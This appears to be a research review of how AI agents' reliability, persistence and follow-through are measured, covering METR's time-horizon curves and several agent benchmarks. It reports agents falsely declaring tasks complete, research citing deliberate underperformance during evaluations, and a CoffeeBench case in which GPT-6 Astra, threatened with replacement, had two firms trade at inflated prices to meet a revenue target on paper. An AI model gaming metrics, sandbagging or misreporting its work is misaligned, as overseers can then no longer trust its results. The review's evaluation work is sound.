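An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. If its success rate per step rises to 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing a 693-step task. The length of task it can handle has grown tenfold, but a benchmark of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

The steps were not independent, however. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To explain this, Sinha and colleagues tested whether models handle long texts less well than short ones and whether they do worse after seeing their own mistakes. They rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors, then measured accuracy on a later turn. Models made more new errors when the record contained more errors. Larger models did this too, but models that reasoned before answering largely did not. The reasoning models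 could also carry out far more steps in a single turn, and GPT-5 completed more than 1,000.

Long tasks are harder than the simple calculation implies when one error leads to others, and easier when the model repairs its errors. Which effect is stronger depends on the task. A crash shows a model that its program has an error, but a running total gives no sign that it is wrong.

### METR's time horizon

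Most work does not divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. About four people typically attempt a task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

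AI agents then attempt each of the same tasks several times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. In January, METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. If t is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is

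p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the length at which the agent has a 50% chance, which is its 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks lengthen. Each doubling of the length divides the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, by 2^β. Solving the formula for t gives the time horizon at any success rate p:

time horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, and for 99% it is 1/99.

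The shallower the slope, the further the 80% horizon falls below the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a shallow slope. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. A manager who reads that the model can do 12-hour tasks, but needs it to succeed four times in five, should therefore give it tasks about a tenth as long.

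The 12-hour figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, says the collection has few very long tasks and the times humans need for them are more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

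METR added longer tasks in its next update, on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal does not say what success rate this is for. METR's headline figures are normally for 50%. At 80% the length would be shorter, perhaps much shorter if success still falls as gradually with task length as it did for Opus 4.6.

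The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. METR also added tasks that no program can score, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Its staff judged none of the models' designs good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close. The working-week figure therefore applies better to tasks with a checkable answer than to tasks that call for judgment.

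### Why METR stops at 80%

For many uses, an 80% success rate is far too low and a 99% horizon would be more informative. METR does not publish one because measuring it would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Such short tasks are hard to design, and it is hard to time people doing them. Faulty tasks would also distort the result more than they do at lower success rates.

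With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, METR's formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. This is an extrapolation, and a different curve would give a different answer. But it shows that a 50% horizon of half a day is a poor guide to performance on work that has to be right nearly every time.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. This is reasonable, since with a constant slope every horizon is a fixed fraction of h, so they all double together. Even so, a 99% horizon that starts at 20 seconds and doubles every 3.6 months would take a little over two years to reach one hour.

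### Constant and declining failure rates

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler account of how success falls with length. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, its success rate will decay like a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of ten hours will complete half of all ten-hour tasks, a quarter of 20-hour tasks and an eighth of 30-hour tasks. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

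p = 2^(−t/T)

Ord's model applies the same compounding calculation to minutes instead of steps. It assumes that the chance of failing in the next moment, after surviving so far, is constant. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines last, this chance is called the hazard rate.

Ord has since abandoned that assumption. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a note from February 2026, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more general curve called a Weibull distribution to METR's data:

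p = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When the shape parameter k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is above 1, the hazard rate rises with time, as it does for an ageing machine, and when k is below 1, it falls. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. At that value, each doubling of the time already survived cuts the hazard rate by about 24%. Ord was persuaded by the consistency of this result across models. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

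The change makes a large difference at high success rates. The table shows several curves' predictions for agents with the same ten-hour 50% horizon. The second row uses Hamilton's typical value for AI agents, and the third uses the 0.37 that Hamilton found for people. The last row uses a METR-style curve with its slope set to match the second row's 80% horizon.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
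|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 9 minutes | 3 hours 13 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 31 seconds | 1 hour 31 minutes | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 0.4 seconds | 28 minutes | 31% |
| METR's curve, β = 0.73 | 69 seconds | 1 hour 31 minutes | 27% |

The first column uses the fact that 0.99 equals 2^(−0.0145). With a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times ten hours, or about nine minutes. With k at 0.6, the fraction becomes 0.0145^(1/0.6), or about 0.00086, which gives a horizon of 31 seconds. An agent with a declining failure rate is better at very long tasks than Ord first supposed and worse at short ones.

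The data do not settle which curve to use. Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data. Ord says the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. The gap in the table is only a little over twofold, because those two rows agree at both 50% and 80%. Most of a twentyfold difference must therefore come from fitted curves that already disagree at 80%, where METR has data. Better measurements at 80% and 90% would narrow the range of 99% estimates but not eliminate it. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

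The hazard rate can decline because some tasks are harder than others, even if the agent doesn't become more careful or better informed as it works. METR records whether an attempt succeeds, and Hamilton inferred the hazard rate by comparing success on tasks of different lengths. Suppose an agent starts 200 tasks. In half of them it has a 50% chance of failing in each hour, and in the other half a 1% chance. About 26% of the tasks fail in the first hour, 17% of the remainder in the second and 11% in the third. The rate falls because most of the hard tasks have already failed, although the risk within each task stays constant.

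This also explains how Hamilton's result can be true even though Sinha and colleagues found that errors become more frequent during a task. Sinha and colleagues held the difficulty of each step fixed, while METR's tasks vary widely in kind. A company should not conclude from the Weibull curve that an agent is safe to leave alone for a sixth hour because it has worked well for five.

### How firm are the estimates?

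A model's 50% horizon can fall by hours when its results improve. METR showed this in a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

A logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures requires a shallower slope, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. A few careless mistakes on trivial tasks can therefore make a model appear able to do longer tasks when measured by its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon rises when those mistakes disappear, so it is the better measure of dependability.

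METR tried about ten other curves and fitting methods, including one that caps the chance of success at 99.5%. The idea for the cap came from research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If an agent fails more than 1% of even the easiest tasks, it has no 99% horizon, because no task is short enough for it to succeed 99% of the time.

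Several other choices matter about as much:

- METR discovered that its software had been making every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.
- When METR left out the 15% or so of tasks that are publicly available, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. Opus 4.6 had done especially well on a handful of long public tasks that involve optimising something.
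- Human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert guesses within a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but METR could not rule out no effect at all.

METR replies that reasonable choices of curve generally leave the results inside its published confidence intervals. This is true, but the intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so it is not very reassuring. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of the statistical choices.

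Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They estimated the relation from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming its shape. Difficulty rose almost in a straight line over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

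Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks they had not used to fit them, and the curves predicted the results better than the standard approach on all 12 of their measures. The improvement came largely from models of about GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the standard and new curves are nearly the same. Their analysis therefore changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

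Because of the flat stretch, splitting a 25-minute task into five-minute pieces could make an agent less likely to complete it. On METR's tasks, each piece might be almost as hard as the whole, and the agent would have to succeed at all five. The flat stretch may be specific to METR's collection, but in other kinds of work, length is an even poorer guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relation between how long video-understanding tasks take people and how often AI succeeds at them, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

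The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the human timings in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes every task look longer by the same factor raises all the horizons together but doesn't change the growth rate. But if METR's best human testers worked on the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the growth rate could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler could not check this and has asked METR for the data.

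### People fail at long tasks too

An agent that succeeds at 50% of ten-hour tasks might be doing at least as well as a professional working under the same conditions. This suggests comparing an agent's success rate at each task length with that of people attempting the same tasks.

For a rough comparison based on Hamilton's estimates, suppose an agent has a k of 0.6, a group of professionals has a k of 0.37, and both have a 50% horizon of ten hours. The agent would complete 84% of one-hour tasks and the professionals 74%. On 40-hour tasks, the agent would complete 20% and the professionals 31%. By this measure, agents are more reliable than people on short tasks and less reliable on long ones, and a single horizon doesn't show either difference. Ord once expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to that of people, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was unremarkable. Hamilton's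 estimate of its k was similar to those for other agents, which Ord finds puzzling and thinks may be due to noise.

The human curve cannot be right at its extreme, where it implies that people succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than half a second. Human failures differ from an agent's. METR's testers could fail by giving up or running out of time, and an employer can respond by finding someone else or allowing another day. A wrong answer that an agent submits as finished may go unnoticed. The testers were also new to the work. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and expects that someone who already knew the project would be faster.

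Human failures also affect the horizons, because METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts. If three people finish a task in two hours and three others give up after six, it counts as a two-hour task. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's present method may therefore understate the length of tasks that agents can do, though the noise in the timings has the opposite effect.

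### What a horizon says about reliability

A time horizon measures how average success falls as tasks get longer, which helps someone decide how large a task to hand over, but it doesn't measure how consistent an agent is on any particular task. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts consisted entirely of successes or entirely of failures, compared with about 60% expected if every task of a given length were equally hard for an agent. METR likewise found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third.

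A user whose agent has just failed a task near its 50% horizon therefore shouldn't expect an even chance on the next try. If the agent's tasks split into thirds as GPT-5's do, the chance would be at most about one in six, because most failures come from tasks the agent never solves.

A horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long an agent keeps working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. An agent with a ten-hour horizon might therefore take two hours to finish a task that takes a person ten. Another might run for three days, retrying the same approach, and still have a horizon of 20 minutes.

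METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with self-contained work, clear instructions and an automatic test of success. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, the time horizon estimated from METR's results is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own staff's tasks.

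A large amount of work is not necessarily a long task in METR's sense. The work must also be coherent and hard to divide among many people, such as tracking down a series of faults where each repair exposes another. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent with a 99% chance of solving each one would have a one-hour horizon at the 99% level, but its chance of solving all thousand would be about 1 in 23,000. Reviewing 80 files is also a short task repeated many times, so an agent with a horizon of a working week may still fail to review them all.

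## How do agent benchmarks measure follow-through?

An agent that leaves part of a job undone may have been unable to finish, or it may have been able to but stopped anyway. A success rate counts both as failures, but they need different fixes. An agent that lacks the skill needs a better model or an easier task, while one that has the skill but didn't use it may only need different instructions or a different scaffold. The steps in the 80-file review were all alike, so the finished ones were evidence that the agent could do the rest. In most work the remaining steps differ from the finished ones, so testers need other evidence of what the agent could have done.

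### Goal-directedness

The most direct method is to test a model's skills one at a time, calculate how well it would do if it used them fully, and compare that with what it actually does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, used this method to measure goal-directedness, which they define as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their formula is

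goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of skills − random score)

A model that uses its skills fully scores 1, and one that does no better than random actions scores 0. A score above 1 means the testers underestimated the model's skills.

The tests take place in a simulated world of toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It isn't told the blocks' heights but can measure them. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so a careful model will measure each block several times and average the results.

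Everitt and colleagues calculated the score the model would get if it fully used its skills. They first gave it a separate test in which it only had to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of the tower task. Each one added errors of the same size to the true block heights, chose the two blocks that looked tallest, and recorded the tower's true height. The average is what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully during the tower task as it did when measuring was its only job.

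Suppose two models each build towers that average 16.2 cm from a set of five blocks. With blocks of these sizes, a random pair averages 15 cm and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. The other numbers in the table are invented.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair of blocks | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Predicted with full use of skills | 17.4 cm | 16.3 cm |
| Actual tower | 16.2 cm | 16.2 cm |
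| Goal-directedness | 1.2 / 2.4 = 0.50 | 1.2 / 1.3 = 0.92 |

Model Y measures badly even when measuring is its only task, and its tower is about as good as it can build. Model X can measure well but gets only half the benefit of that skill when it builds its tower. Its result is about as bad as if it had measured three of the blocks carefully and ignored the other two.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. The tasks included dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building those towers while some of the models' actions went wrong and they were interrupted by irrelevant text from Wikipedia. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it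 was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway.

The longer text in the larger tasks did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not close most of the gap. The models also ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable characteristic of a model, at least in block-building tasks. Everitt and colleagues would want to see this hold across hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

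The method can miss carelessness if a model is equally careless in the separate skill tests, because the predicted score will then be too low and the model will appear to use its skills fully. Deliberate underperformance would have the same effect, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites research in which models did underperform during evaluations. The score also reflects results rather than the amount of work, so a model could take far fewer measurements and lose little. Measuring each of five blocks once would capture more than four-fifths of the possible gain.

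Two exclusions further limit the results. Everitt and colleagues left out runs in which a model failed to finish within about 100 steps, although some of those runs may have failed for lack of follow-through. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the simulation's replies. Most current agents use such models.

### Persistence

Some tasks have no natural end. For example, a program can nearly always be made a little faster, so the result depends partly on how long the agent keeps working. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 such tasks in computing and machine learning. Each task starts with a working but deliberately inefficient program. The agent has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it, with no limit on how often it can test its changes.

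For tasks about speed, the score is

score = ½ × log(starting time / final time) / log(starting time / reference time)

The reference time comes from a solution written by a person. An agent scores 0 if it makes no improvement and 0.5 if it matches the reference, and the score cannot exceed 1. In one task, the starting program takes about 750 milliseconds and the reference solution takes 100. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.6 cut the time to 18 milliseconds through 44 rounds of editing and testing, for a score of about 0.93. Three other models got stuck between 50 and 80 milliseconds, for scores of 0.56 to 0.67. Grok 4.20 ran the test script once and then stopped.

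Across all tasks, Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.50 and GPT-5.4 0.36. Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence in testing and editing predicts the final score better than the quality of the first attempt does. Models that took more steps and worked for longer tended to score higher. But a model that can find more improvements also has more reason to continue, so some of the persistence may result from ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro fits their conclusion poorly, because it came second with a median of only 12 steps, compared with 57 for Opus 4.6.

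A comparison of scaffolds comes closer to an experiment. Xu and colleagues ran four models on 25 of the tasks in two other scaffolds, one of which included extra instructions not to submit the first working version. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.64 with those instructions and 0.21 in the other, more lightweight scaffold. MiMo-V2.5 scored 0.20 higher in the scaffold with the instructions than in the main one, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.13 higher. These models evidently had ability they weren't using.

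GPT-5.4 does not fit this explanation. Xu and colleagues attribute its low rank mainly to stopping too early, yet it scored 0.03 lower in the scaffold that told it to keep going. It did best, at 0.50, in the lightweight scaffold. The scaffolds differ in more than their instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those instructions, but it suggests that GPT-5.4 needed something other than being told to keep going.

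An agent can also persist for too long. About a quarter of the runs by the 11 main models scored zero, and Xu and colleagues examined all 302 of these by hand. Some agents kept working until time ran out and never submitted anything. In 9 of its 12 attempts at programming graphics chips, DeepSeek V4 Pro took fewer than ten actions before the deadline because it spent so long reasoning. They classed other failures as "capability gap", which includes both wrong answers and agents that gave up early without improving the program. Because this category mixes inability with low effort, its size doesn't measure either one.

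Early stopping was also the most common type of failure in *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act for patients in long cases. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. In nearly all of those 744 runs, the agent had done some of the work. Raising the limit would do little for Gemini 3.7 Flash, because all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before reaching it. Even so, *BABA-Bench* attributes failure mainly to agents' inability to find the route to a solution, so an agent that stops early may have done so because it didn't know what else to try.

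Testers therefore cannot treat the number of steps as a score for diligence. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, by Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, introduces a benchmark of 200 reported software faults that need no code change. The diligent response is to investigate and then leave the code alone, and an agent that keeps editing does worse.

### Jobs that last for weeks or months

Another way to separate ability from follow-through is to make each step easy and the whole job long. *Vending-Bench* (2025) did this with a simulated vending machine business. Each task is very simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. When an agent fails at something it managed earlier, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason, although the agent may have lost track of its records.

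*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) puts models in charge of a simulated company's finances and describes two failures in detail. GPT-5.4 looked at the company's position in the opening month, never revisited its analysis, and did nothing on 99.1% of its turns until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B stayed busy with forecasts and market research but almost never closed the company's books, and put off raising money until it was nearly too late. A count of tool calls would make the second agent look far more diligent than the first, though both let the company fail. These are two selected cases, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

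*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline for inactivity. It simulates six firms that grow, roast and sell coffee for 90 days, each run by an AI agent, and the score is the net income of one roaster. A roaster that only waits loses $2,806 because it still has daily costs. All eight models did better than this, so none had simply stopped trading. Three earned less than a roaster following simple fixed rules for buying and selling.

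Net income is a useful overall score, but it combines follow-through with business judgment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average and Claude Opus 5.5 earned $5,577, although Opus had slightly higher sales. Sonnet made more because it bought beans more cheaply and charged more for coffee. The clearest evidence about follow-through comes from changing one model's reasoning effort. At the lowest setting, Sonnet kept a profit margin of 48%, close to its usual 52%, but sold less than half as much. It could still make good deals but made fewer of them. However, two of the eight models earned more at the lowest setting, though their results varied widely between runs.

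A benchmark can also score understanding, action and results separately. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) does this in simulated wholesale businesses where neglect causes losses only later, for example when customers leave. It measures whether an agent writes down the right diagnosis, acts on it consistently and increases profit. It also replays saved situations to find out how a missed action affected the outcome. After training, an agent managing an unfamiliar business kept its commitments to customers more consistently and had fewer quarters with severe losses, but the effect on profit remained uncertain. Scoring only profit could have missed the improvement in follow-through.

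*VibeLifeBench* (2026) applies the idea to personal errands. Its tasks follow scripted timelines, with a median length of 29 days and a maximum of several months, during which events disrupt the agent's plan. At the end, the plan or document the agent produces must be consistent, meet the conditions set at the start and reflect everything that has happened since. This check will catch an agent that forgets a promise from the first week. The final document may not show why the agent failed, since an agent that never noticed a change can produce the same outdated plan as one that noticed it and did nothing.

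### Doing every part of a request

A model can also leave work out of a single answer. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model for answers with several parts or a stated length. GPT-4o gave five items when asked for at least eight. When asked for a 1,000-word essay, GPT-4o wrote 326 words and the DeepSeek model wrote 130.

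Ma and Liu then added an instruction to be as detailed and thorough as possible. GPT-4o's essay grew to 988 words, so the model had been able to write one of the right length. But its list became slightly shorter, so the instruction did not always help. The test's main weakness is its size, as it reports only five combinations of model and prompt. Ma and Liu also raised the temperature when they added the instruction, so they can't be sure which change had the effect. Both models are old, and the test covered chat answers, not agents' work.

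When a model leaves out parts of a task, the cause may be small oversights rather than a choice to save effort. Ma and Liu cite earlier research by Harada and others in which GPT-4o followed all ten instructions only about 15% of the time. A model that followed each instruction independently 83% of the time would get the same result (0.83^10 ≈ 0.15).

*LIFEBench* (2025), which tests whether models write to a requested length, found that some models openly declined requests as too long or impractical, or supplied an outline instead. Users who receive an outline with an explanation know what is missing, but they may not know if they receive five items presented as a complete list.

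### Noticing problems that nobody mentioned

People usually expect a careful worker to tell them of problems they didn't know to ask about. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman test whether agents do this with DiscRun-Bench, in which agents prepare real data for analysis. The data contain hazards such as unconverted units, gaps in coverage or sources that disagree. Some versions of a task name a hazard in the instructions, while others leave the agent to discover it. The benchmark scores the accuracy of the data separately from whether the agent warned the user about the hazards.

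Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 76% of the hazards it was told to look for and 57% of those its instructions didn't mention. When Chen and Arifuzzaman put the same model in a scaffold that made it plan before starting and check its answer at the end, the rates rose to 93% and 74%. The model could evidently notice many of the hazards it had been missing, and they conclude that silent failures depend partly on what the scaffold requires a model to do.

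Some hazards were much harder to notice than others, which a single discovery rate does not show. Without the new scaffold, Haiku missed 1 of 19 problems with units but all 18 cases where the data did not match their documentation.

The scaffold also raised the average task score from 0.71 to 0.90, but nearly half of that gain was unrelated to care. Haiku often submitted acceptable answers in slightly the wrong format, and the new scaffold accepted them. Planning accounted for 57% of the gain, while checking and correcting the finished answer accounted for only 6%. The scaffold did not help two weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave up after two or three steps, while GPT-4o-mini continued until it ran out of room for more text.

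The benchmark detects warnings by searching for particular words and phrases. This method gives the same result every time and doesn't rely on another model's judgment, but it can give an agent credit for words it didn't act on. In one case, GPT-4o-mini repeated language from the documentation in its explanation while its program did something else.

### Errands and trust

An agent scored only on finishing its work has an incentive to overstep what the user permitted, for example by spending too much. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores completion and trust on the same runs, so the scores show when an agent improves one at the expense of the other. The researchers work for Wajo and evaluate its own assistant, Fo, so the company has an interest in the result.

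The agents run errands in a simulated world of shops, clinics, contractors and friends. The main completion score comes from 104 errands and the main trust score from 60 traps, and each agent attempts every errand and trap three times. In a typical trap, a building manager asks the agent to email a removal company that the user never asked it to contact. Each trap has a matching case in which the user does want the agent to act, so an agent can't look safe by refusing everything. On the traps, the graders also record whether the agent reached the user's goal. An agent doesn't fail just for asking the user a question, but Olieslagers and colleagues report how often the user had to reply to each agent.

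Fo completed 71% of the errands and avoided violations in 94% of the traps. Three models with the same tools but only a one-sentence instruction completed 50% to 64% and avoided violations in 59% to 75%. On the traps, Fo reached the user's goal without a violation in 85% of runs, compared with 48% to 66% for the three models. Fo's lead in completion over the strongest of them, Claude Opus 5.5, could be due to chance.

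One group of 14 errands measures follow-through directly. The agent has to complete every follow-up task, such as scheduling a promised reminder or telling a contractor that the user no longer needs a quote. The table compares these errands with a group in which the agent has to look up a missing detail.

| Agent | Finding details | Following through |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67% | 36% |
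| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 42% |
| Fo without its safety checks | 79% | 70% |
| Fo | 79% | 65% |

Fo runs on one of the three models in the table. Olieslagers and colleagues do not say which, but whichever it is, Fo's scaffold raised follow-through by at least 23 percentage points. For example, when a user put off a decision until after the weekend, the scaffold led Fo to add the decision to a task list and schedule a check. The plain model only replied, or offered a reminder without setting one. Since all the agents had the same tools, the plain models' low scores on these errands do not show that they lacked the ability.

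The size of this effect is uncertain. The test has only fourteen errands, and Wajo wrote both the errands and the scaffold, so the test may favour habits the company built into its product. Some errands also require more than the user requested. In one, the user asks for a set of candles costing up to $70, and the agent fails if it pays the full $62 without finding a discount code in the shop's online basket. Opus 5.5 missed the code in all three runs. Missing a discount the user would have liked is a different fault from leaving requested work undone.

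### Checking that the work is done

An agent's own report isn't enough to establish that it finished a task, because a model can say a task is complete when it isn't. Agents in *BABA-Bench* often did this while required work remained. Olieslagers and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported tasks as done when the computer system's records showed otherwise. Testers therefore need evidence from outside the report, though each kind has gaps.

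| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final state of files, accounts and bookings | Whether the required result exists, and whether anything else changed | Reading and checking that leave no trace, and steps taken without permission |
| Log of actions | Which files the agent opened, which tests it ran, and in what order | Whether the agent used what it read |
| Hidden tests | Whether the result works on cases the agent has not seen | Work that the tests do not cover |
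| Planted problems | Whether the agent found something known to be there | Care taken over everything else |

Testing an agent's coverage, verification and honesty requires both its log and the final state. To check coverage, a tester lists everything the request includes and looks for each item in the log or the final state. To check verification, the tester looks for a step where the agent checked its work, such as running a test after the last edit. To check honesty, the tester compares each claim in the agent's report with the log and the final state.

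Olieslagers and colleagues first use a program to read the records of every simulated business and mailbox, then to search the log for steps such as paying a fee before the user approved it. Language models judge only what these checks can't settle. On the email tasks, two models from different companies do this judging, and the run doesn't count if they disagree. Some of the traps test for false claims, such as reporting an order that the agent never placed. The three plain models made false or unsupported claims in 16 of 67 runs on these email tasks, and Fo made none in 20 runs.

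Scoring an agent by the final state can be misleading when the agent can manufacture the result. In one version of CoffeeBench, Sugiura and colleagues told two rival roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 in revenue. When GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, they sold each other equal amounts of coffee at about 60 times the market price, and each recorded $30,000 in revenue. Both met the target on paper, and the fault was obvious only from the record of individual trades.

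Judgments of an agent's report are uncertain. In *BABA-Bench*, reviewers read the final reports without knowing which model had written them or how the work had been graded. Their agreement was only 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, before other reviewers settled the differences. Using a language model as the judge does not easily solve this. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a model's ratings of how trustworthy an agent seemed correlated only weakly (0.23) with whether the agent had taken the task as far as the user wanted. In 77% of the cases where users wanted the agent to carry out the work, it never made a valid attempt.

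### What the designs measure

| Design | Persistence | Thoroughness | Honesty about unfinished work | Separates ability from effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness tests | Yes, by rebuilding a fallen tower | Yes, by repeated measurement | No | Yes |
| AutoLab | Yes | Only as it affects the score | No | Partly, by changing the scaffold |
| CoffeeBench | Partly, over 90 simulated days | Only as it affects profit | No | Partly, by changing reasoning effort |
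| VibeLifeBench | Yes, over simulated weeks | Yes, in the final plan | Partly, if the plan must record what went wrong | No |
| DiscRun-Bench | No | Yes, for hazards in data | Partly, through warnings about the data | Partly, by naming hazards and changing the scaffold |
| Wajo's errands | Yes, after setbacks | Yes, for loose ends | Partly, through false claims | Partly, by changing the scaffold |
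| Ma and Liu's prompts | No | Yes, for parts and length | No | Partly, by asking again |

None of these designs measures every part of diligence. Only the goal-directedness tests calculate what a model would achieve if it used its skills fully, and they use toy blocks. The more realistic tests show that a different instruction or scaffold can get a model to do more work, but not how much more it could have done.

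The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues remain the most direct test of whether agents admit to leaving work out, but they cover only one kind of work, which is easy to count. Testing the same thing on a legal opinion or a research project would first require deciding what a complete job includes, and experts might disagree about that.

All of these tests also take place in conditions that researchers set up for the purpose. None compares an agent's work in the test with its everyday work, as researchers did for supermarket cashiers using till records. It is unknown how well an agent's score predicts its everyday follow-through.

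## Is reliability a separate property of AI systems or a by-product of capability?

Reliability is partly a by-product of capability. More accurate AI agents score much higher on some measures of reliability but barely higher on others. Thoroughness is easier to separate from capability, because a company can change how thoroughly an agent works without retraining the model.

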